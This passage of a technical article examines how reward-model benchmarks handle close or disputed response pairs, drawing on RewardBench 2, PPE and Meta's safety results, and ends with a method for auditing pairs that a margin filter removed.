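They also tested whether a small score gap could identify the pairs on which annotators had strong and opposite preferences. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 across the two datasets, so searching for disputes among the smallest score gaps would work slightly worse than picking pairs at random.

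Reward models that predict a spread of opinion did better. One version predicts an average and a variance for each response's score, with a large variance meaning that annotators are likely to disagree. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with about the same pairwise accuracy as an ordinary model. Another version predicts how likely an annotator is to give each rating from 1 to 5, then multiplies the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. The product is 0.09 if both probabilities are 30%, but only 0.006 if they are 2% and 30%. This version scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which is good enough to help choose pairs for review but not to decide which pairs are safe to ignore.

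Language models that judge pairs directly have a similar problem. On MultiPref, the judge in this study named a winner slightly more often when annotators strongly disagreed (76.0% of pairs) than when they agreed (73.1%). It did recognise some ties, naming a winner in only 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators called equal. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

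The researchers then used the rating-based model to search WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real user prompts. They read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of these, some language models complied and others refused, and the judge favoured the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. In six of those, a language model asked the user for clarification, and its response lost in five. Without a random sample of WildBench prompts, it is hard to say how much better the search was than reading prompts at random, but it found many cases that a developer would want to see.

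Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general capability, because a judge that always rewards compliance penalises developers who chose a cautious policy. That is reasonable for a general ranking, but the prompts belong in a separate test, because they are among the most useful in the benchmark for a developer who wants to know whether a reward model will teach a chatbot to comply with dangerous requests.

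### Similar answers with a checkable difference

Some pairs of responses look equally good to a casual reader, but a program can show that one response is wrong. Label noise is therefore a poor explanation for a reward model's failures on these pairs.

The Precise Instruction Following subset of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues took prompts from real users and added a constraint to each, such as answering without the letter "u". A program checked which responses met the constraint. Each test item combines one response that met it with three that did not, and the researchers checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not otherwise made the response worse.

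| Reward model | Safety | Focus | Precise Instruction Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 80.5% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5% | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9% | 91.7% | 37.5% |

In the Focus subset, the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt, so they are off topic or unhelpful. The last model in the table nearly always rejects these, but when the difference is a broken constraint it scores 37.5%, not far above the 25% chance level. If scores are normally distributed around the true quality, 37.5% with four options corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 62%, and the best model's 66.3% corresponds to about 83%. The best model's result leaves room for improvement but shows that reward models can learn to detect broken constraints.

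The results don't prove that reward models fail on near-ties as annotators would define them, because the benchmark has no stated margins. A stray "u" is easy to overlook, so hurried annotators might call many of these pairs equal, but they might spot other violations at once. An evaluator could check by asking ordinary annotators to compare a few dozen of these pairs without telling them what to look for.

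RM-Bench, released in 2024, also tests reward models on subtle differences and variations in style. The WildReward models scored below 80% on its normal-difficulty pairs. Malik and colleagues list RM-Bench among the benchmarks that take their prompts from existing sources. They used new prompts for most of RewardBench 2 to reduce the chance that developers had trained on them.

For Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark that also contains the Chatbot Arena pairs, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a single language model. They used existing programs, such as tests for code, to mark each answer right or wrong, then paired right answers with wrong ones. The errors were the model's own rather than deliberately inserted, so these pairs resemble the choices a reward model faces when a language model produces several answers in the same style.

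The best reward model chose the correct answer in 69% of these pairs on average. On graduate-level science questions, no system in the comparison scored above 63%. On the coding problems, one reward model scored 49% and another 44%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

Length explains some of these failures. PPE's simple baseline, which favours the longer answer, agreed with 59.8% of the human votes from Chatbot Arena, a higher rate than five of the 13 trained reward models. On the coding pairs, it chose the correct program only 31% of the time, because the wrong program was usually longer. A reward model that learned to favour longer answers from human votes would therefore score better on the human-vote half of the benchmark but tend to select broken code in the other half.

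PPE also reports accuracy on the Arena pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer. Starling-RM-34B scored 62.9% on all the human-preference pairs but 39.2% on these. The gap suggests length bias, but somewhat exaggerates it. Voters generally prefer longer answers, so selecting pairs where the shorter one won may also select some mistaken votes.

### Where Meta's safety model made its mistakes

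Meta's 2023 results give the best support for the opposite view, that most errors on hard pairs are not serious. Meta's engineers grouped the safety test pairs by whether each response was safe and reported the safety reward model's accuracy for each group. They also tested an extra loss term that trained the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

| | All pairs | Safe chosen, unsafe rejected | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe responses caught |
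|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra term | 63.7% | 93.0% | 56.0% | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| With the extra term | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

The final model was right on 94.3% of the pairs in which only the rejected response was unsafe. If the 64.5% average pools all three groups, these pairs made up 13% to 20% of the test but only 2% to 3% of the model's mistakes. The rest of its mistakes were on pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate how often the model preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

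However, two unsafe responses can differ greatly in how much harm they would do. One may encourage a bad plan in vague terms while the other gives working instructions. Some of the errors on these pairs, where accuracy was 59.9%, could therefore be serious. The safety categories also depend on reviewers noticing the danger. If they overlooked the overdose in the medicine example, the pair would count as one with two safe responses. The table has no group for pairs in which annotators chose an unsafe response over a safe one, where some of the annotators' worst errors would appear.

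The last column gives the share of unsafe responses that scored below a fixed threshold. The extra term raised this share by 17.4 points but raised overall pairwise accuracy by only 0.8, so someone who compared only average accuracy would hardly have noticed the change. Part of the increase might come from lower scores for all responses, which the table can't rule out because it doesn't report how many safe responses also fell below the threshold.

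### Do close pairs matter when a reward model is used?

Best-of-n selection depends on how well the reward model compares good answers. As a language model writes more answers to a prompt, the best two tend to be closer in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best two, in standard deviations from the average answer, is as follows.

| Answers sampled (n) | Best answer | Second-best answer | Gap |
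|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.15 | 0.36 |

If one standard deviation equals a Bradley-Terry gap of 1, and the gap between the best and second best of 16 answers is 0.48, people would choose the best answer only about 62% of the time. A margin filter could easily remove this pair from a test, even though the choice between these two answers decides which one the user sees.

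Confusing the best and second-best answers, however, lowers quality only a little. A reward model that always picked the second best of 16 would still gain 1.28 standard deviations over a random answer, or 73% of the gain from always picking the best. If all errors were like this, an evaluator could concentrate on whether the model avoids average and bad answers.

The calculation changes when the reward model gives high scores to answers with a particular flaw. Suppose 2% of a language model's answers include an invented citation, and the reward model always ranks these first because they look well supported. With 16 answers to choose from, the chance that at least one has an invented citation is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, so the user sees the flaw that often. In a test of random pairs of the language model's answers, fewer than 4% would contain an invented citation. Even if every label were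 correct, the flaw could lower accuracy by at most 4 points. If annotators also preferred the answers with invented citations, it wouldn't lower accuracy at all.

If the citations had no effect on a reward model's scores, the rate would stay at 2%. It is therefore worth testing whether a flaw raises a reward model's scores or has no effect on them. A handful of mistakes is too few to tell, but 30 or 40 pairs with the same flaw are usually enough.

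The RMB benchmark by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to this use by including lists of one better response and at least two worse ones. A reward model passes a list only if it ranks the better response first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Eurus-RM-7b on the harmlessness pairs, 76.4% to 69.3%, but Eurus led on the harmlessness lists, 54.3% to 51.8%. A model can do well on most pairs and still fail many lists, because ranking one worse response above the better one fails the whole list. Zhou and colleagues report that list results track the outcome of best-of-n selection on other benchmarks more closely than pairwise results do.

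### Accuracy and the language models that result

The most direct way to learn which errors matter is to train language models with different reward models and compare the results. Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models. Each one scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts and supplied pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers used these pairs to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models, without knowing which was which.

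| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, similar responses | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 65.8% | 55.8% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 64.3% | 54.0% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60.8% | 45.8% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 58.6% | 54.0% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 60.0% | 56.8% | 1189 |
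| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.7% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 55.9% | 54.5% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 59.0% | 52.4% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 57.7% | 62.7% | 1172 |

The untrained model had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that users could detect.

Accuracy on similar responses was within 2 points of overall accuracy for every reward model here. Similar responses were evidently not much harder to rank, which suggests they are a poor substitute for pairs on which people see little difference in quality. Calculated from the table, the correlation with the final rating is 0.71 for overall accuracy and 0.70 for accuracy on similar responses. The conclusion would probably have been the same without similar responses, or with only them. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.7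 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9.

The column for shorter answers has a correlation of −0.36 with the rating, which could easily be due to chance. Nemotron was best at identifying when voters preferred the shorter answer, yet the model trained with it came last. This doesn't show that length bias is harmless, because the same public supplied the test labels and judged the trained models, so a taste shared by both groups of voters would count in a model's favour twice. Detecting harm from such a bias requires a measure other than popularity, such as whether the code works.

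Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the final rating better than its average did. Accuracy correlated most strongly with the final rating, at 0.80, when they used a score near the low end of each model's range across categories such as mathematics, coding and similar responses. They suggest that a language model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. This is an argument for reporting rare failures separately, although nine models are too few to establish that the difference between 0.80 and 0.7 is real.

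The choice of metric also depends on how the reward model or judge will be used. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, LMArena's account of PPE, suggests using accuracy on individual pairs to evaluate reward models for training, and correlation with voters' ranking of language models to evaluate judges that produce leaderboards. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered 20 language models almost exactly as voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but had the lowest pairwise accuracy of any system in the comparison. Its mistakes largely cancelled out in the ranking, but a language model trained with it would learn from each of them.

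In a larger study comparing two uses of reward models, Malik and colleagues tested 113 models for best-of-16 selection on mathematics, coding, factual questions and other tasks. Average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results. The Factuality subset, which tests for hallucinations and other basic errors, was the most predictive. The Focus and Ties subsets were less predictive.

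Reinforcement learning gave different results. The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) with 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks before this training. Weak reward models led to weak performance, but all the suitable ones with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similar performance, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

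Compatibility with the language model's training mattered more. Performance fell sharply when the reward model and the language model it trained came from different starting models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model.

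They place these results alongside two other papers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) examined whether accuracy benchmarks correlate with downstream performance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) found that accuracy is not enough to predict how well a reward model will work in RLHF, and that the variance of its scores across the language model's answers to a prompt also matters.

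The usual RLHF objective shows why the size of a score gap can matter even if the ranking is correct. It rewards high scores but charges a penalty, with weight β (beta), for moving away from the original language model. At the optimum, the odds of giving answer A instead of answer B change by this factor:

exp((rA − rB) / β)

Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, a score gap of 0.01 would multiply the odds by 1.2, and a gap of 0.1 by 7.4. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly has 100% pairwise accuracy whatever the size of its score gaps, but if it gives all the answers nearly the same score, training will barely change the language model. Real training runs stop before the optimum, so these factors show which way training pushes the language model but overstate how far it moves.

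The same formula makes an overconfident score on a disputed pair more worrying. A predicted preference of 76%, the Skywork model's average on human ties, corresponds to a score gap of about 1.15. Dividing that by 0.05 gives an exponent of 23. If a developer used those scores without rescaling them, the optimal language model would almost never give one of two answers that people liked equally. If one answer were a refusal and the other a dangerous reply, the chatbot would almost always give whichever the reward model scored higher, even though annotators could not settle which was better.

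None of these studies trained language models with reward models that differed only on close pairs, so they can't show how much close pairs matter on their own. They show that average accuracy is a fairly good guide for best-of-n selection and a weaker one for reinforcement learning, and that evaluators still need to examine the errors in both cases.

### How to audit the pairs a filter removed

To estimate how many serious failures a margin filter has hidden, reviewers can audit a sample of the removed pairs. This requires far fewer labels than relabelling the whole test set.

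1. Keep every removed pair, along with its individual votes and the reason for its removal.
2. Draw a random sample, and mix in some pairs that the filter kept, so that reviewers cannot assume every pair is doubtful.
3. Have two qualified reviewers examine each pair independently with a written rubric. They should check facts and run code where possible, without seeing the original votes or any reward model's scores.
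4. Ask them which response is better and, as a separate question, what could happen if someone relied on the worse one. A scale from 0 (no effect) to 3 (serious harm or loss) is enough.
5. Let the reviewers compare their reasons, then sort each pair into one of the groups in the next table.
6. Score the reward model against the adjudicated labels and count its consequential errors, meaning wrong rankings that could have serious results in use.

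| Group | What reviewers find | Invented example | What to do with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True tie | No relevant difference | Two correct recipes with the steps worded differently | Leave it out of accuracy and use it to test how the model handles ties |
| Recoverable label | A difference that both accept once they have checked it | One of two similar programs deletes the user's backup | Restore it with the adjudicated label |
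| Contested values | Agreement on the facts but not on which response is better | A frank answer and a refusal to a question about drug use | Keep the votes and report the model's choice separately |

Rating consequences separately keeps evaluators from assuming that a small margin means a minor error. A wrong unit in an engineering calculation, for example, can be both hard to spot and disastrous. Contested pairs also need a consequence rating, because reviewers can agree that a decision about whether to refuse a request is important even if they would decide it differently. The developer then has to set a policy. The evaluator can score the reward model against that policy, but should not present the result as agreement with human preference.

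The number of pairs to review depends on how common the failures are. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter removes 300 pairs and the reward model makes consequential errors on 24 of them. A random sample of 36 of the removed pairs has about a 96% chance of including at least one of these errors. If reviewers recognise only four in five of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 91%.

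Finding one error is easier than estimating how many there are. The sample would contain about three errors on average. If reviewers found exactly three, the best estimate for the removed pairs would be 25 errors, but the 95% interval would run from roughly 6 to 65. If they found none, as many as 22 could remain among the 300. The evaluator should report that upper limit rather than describe the removed pairs as harmless.

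A sample that targets high-risk topics finds more serious failures than a simple random sample of the same size. Suppose 60 of the 300 removed pairs concern medicine, law, security or code that changes files, and 18 of the 24 consequential errors are among them. Reviewing 24 of those pairs and 12 of the other 240 would uncover between seven and eight errors on average, compared with about three from a simple random sample of 36. To estimate the total, the evaluator multiplies the errors found in the high-risk group by 2.5 and those in the other group by 20. The other group still needs some random sampling because it may contain a kind of failure that nobody expected.

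Other useful targets are pairs with one strongly dissenting vote, pairs in which only one response is a refusal, and pairs in which the preferred answer is much longer. A reward model that predicts divided opinion can suggest more pairs. The evaluator should not rely on small score gaps from the tested model to find them, since that model may score the worse response much higher in the pairs that matter.

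Reviewers make mistakes too. The two experts who labelled each MultiPref pair disagreed about half the time, so expertise alone does not guarantee a reliable label. A rubric helps if it replaces general impressions with specific factual questions, such as whether the dose is within the recommended range. If two reviewers have checked the same facts and still disagree, a tie-breaking third vote would only hide the disagreement. The pairs that the filter kept serve as a control. If reviewers also overturn many of those labels, either the original test has a wider problem or the reviewers are too eager to find errors.

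The evaluator should publish the number of consequential errors next to the accuracy figure, because averaging them in would nearly hide them again. In the invented 1,000-pair test, the model scored 83.2% after the filter removed the closest 300 pairs. Putting back only the 24 consequential errors would lower accuracy to 80.4%. Few readers would guess from that drop that the model had preferred dangerous or destructive answers 24 times.

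### Could separate verified tests do the same job?

For any failure that a program can check, adding a test with verified answers is a better choice than the audit. RewardBench 2 and PPE already measure whether reward models overlook broken constraints, wrong sums and faulty code. Their labels are usually more reliable than votes on close pairs, and rerunning them for a new reward model takes little effort.

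Such tests cover only the failures their designers anticipated. The correctness half of PPE uses five established benchmarks for which checking programs already existed. No comparable program can check whether advice to a grieving person is cruel or whether a contract summary omits an important clause. An audit of removed pairs uses real user prompts and can find failures that no benchmark has a category for.

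Planted errors may also differ from the errors that language models make naturally, which is why Frick and colleagues criticise tests that create wrong answers by altering good ones. RewardBench 2 uses natural answers for mathematics and precise instructions, but some of its Factuality answers come from language models told to include subtle mistakes. Two language models then had to agree on whether each answer was accurate, and people checked only some of the results, so an error that both models missed could remain in the labels.

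The largest gap is in cases involving contested values. Malik and colleagues deliberately kept the Safety subset conservative in areas where users might disagree about what a language model should do. This makes its labels easier to defend but leaves out many of the refusals that divided annotators in MultiPref. The developer has to decide on a policy before these cases can have correct labels.

The two methods work best in sequence. A developer can run verified tests on every new reward model and repeat the audit when the filter, the annotators or the source of the responses changes. When reviewers find a serious failure that a program or a clear rule can detect, the developer can add more examples of it to the verified tests. After the audit that uncovered the deleted backup, for instance, the developer could add 50 pairs in which one program destroys data and the other does not.
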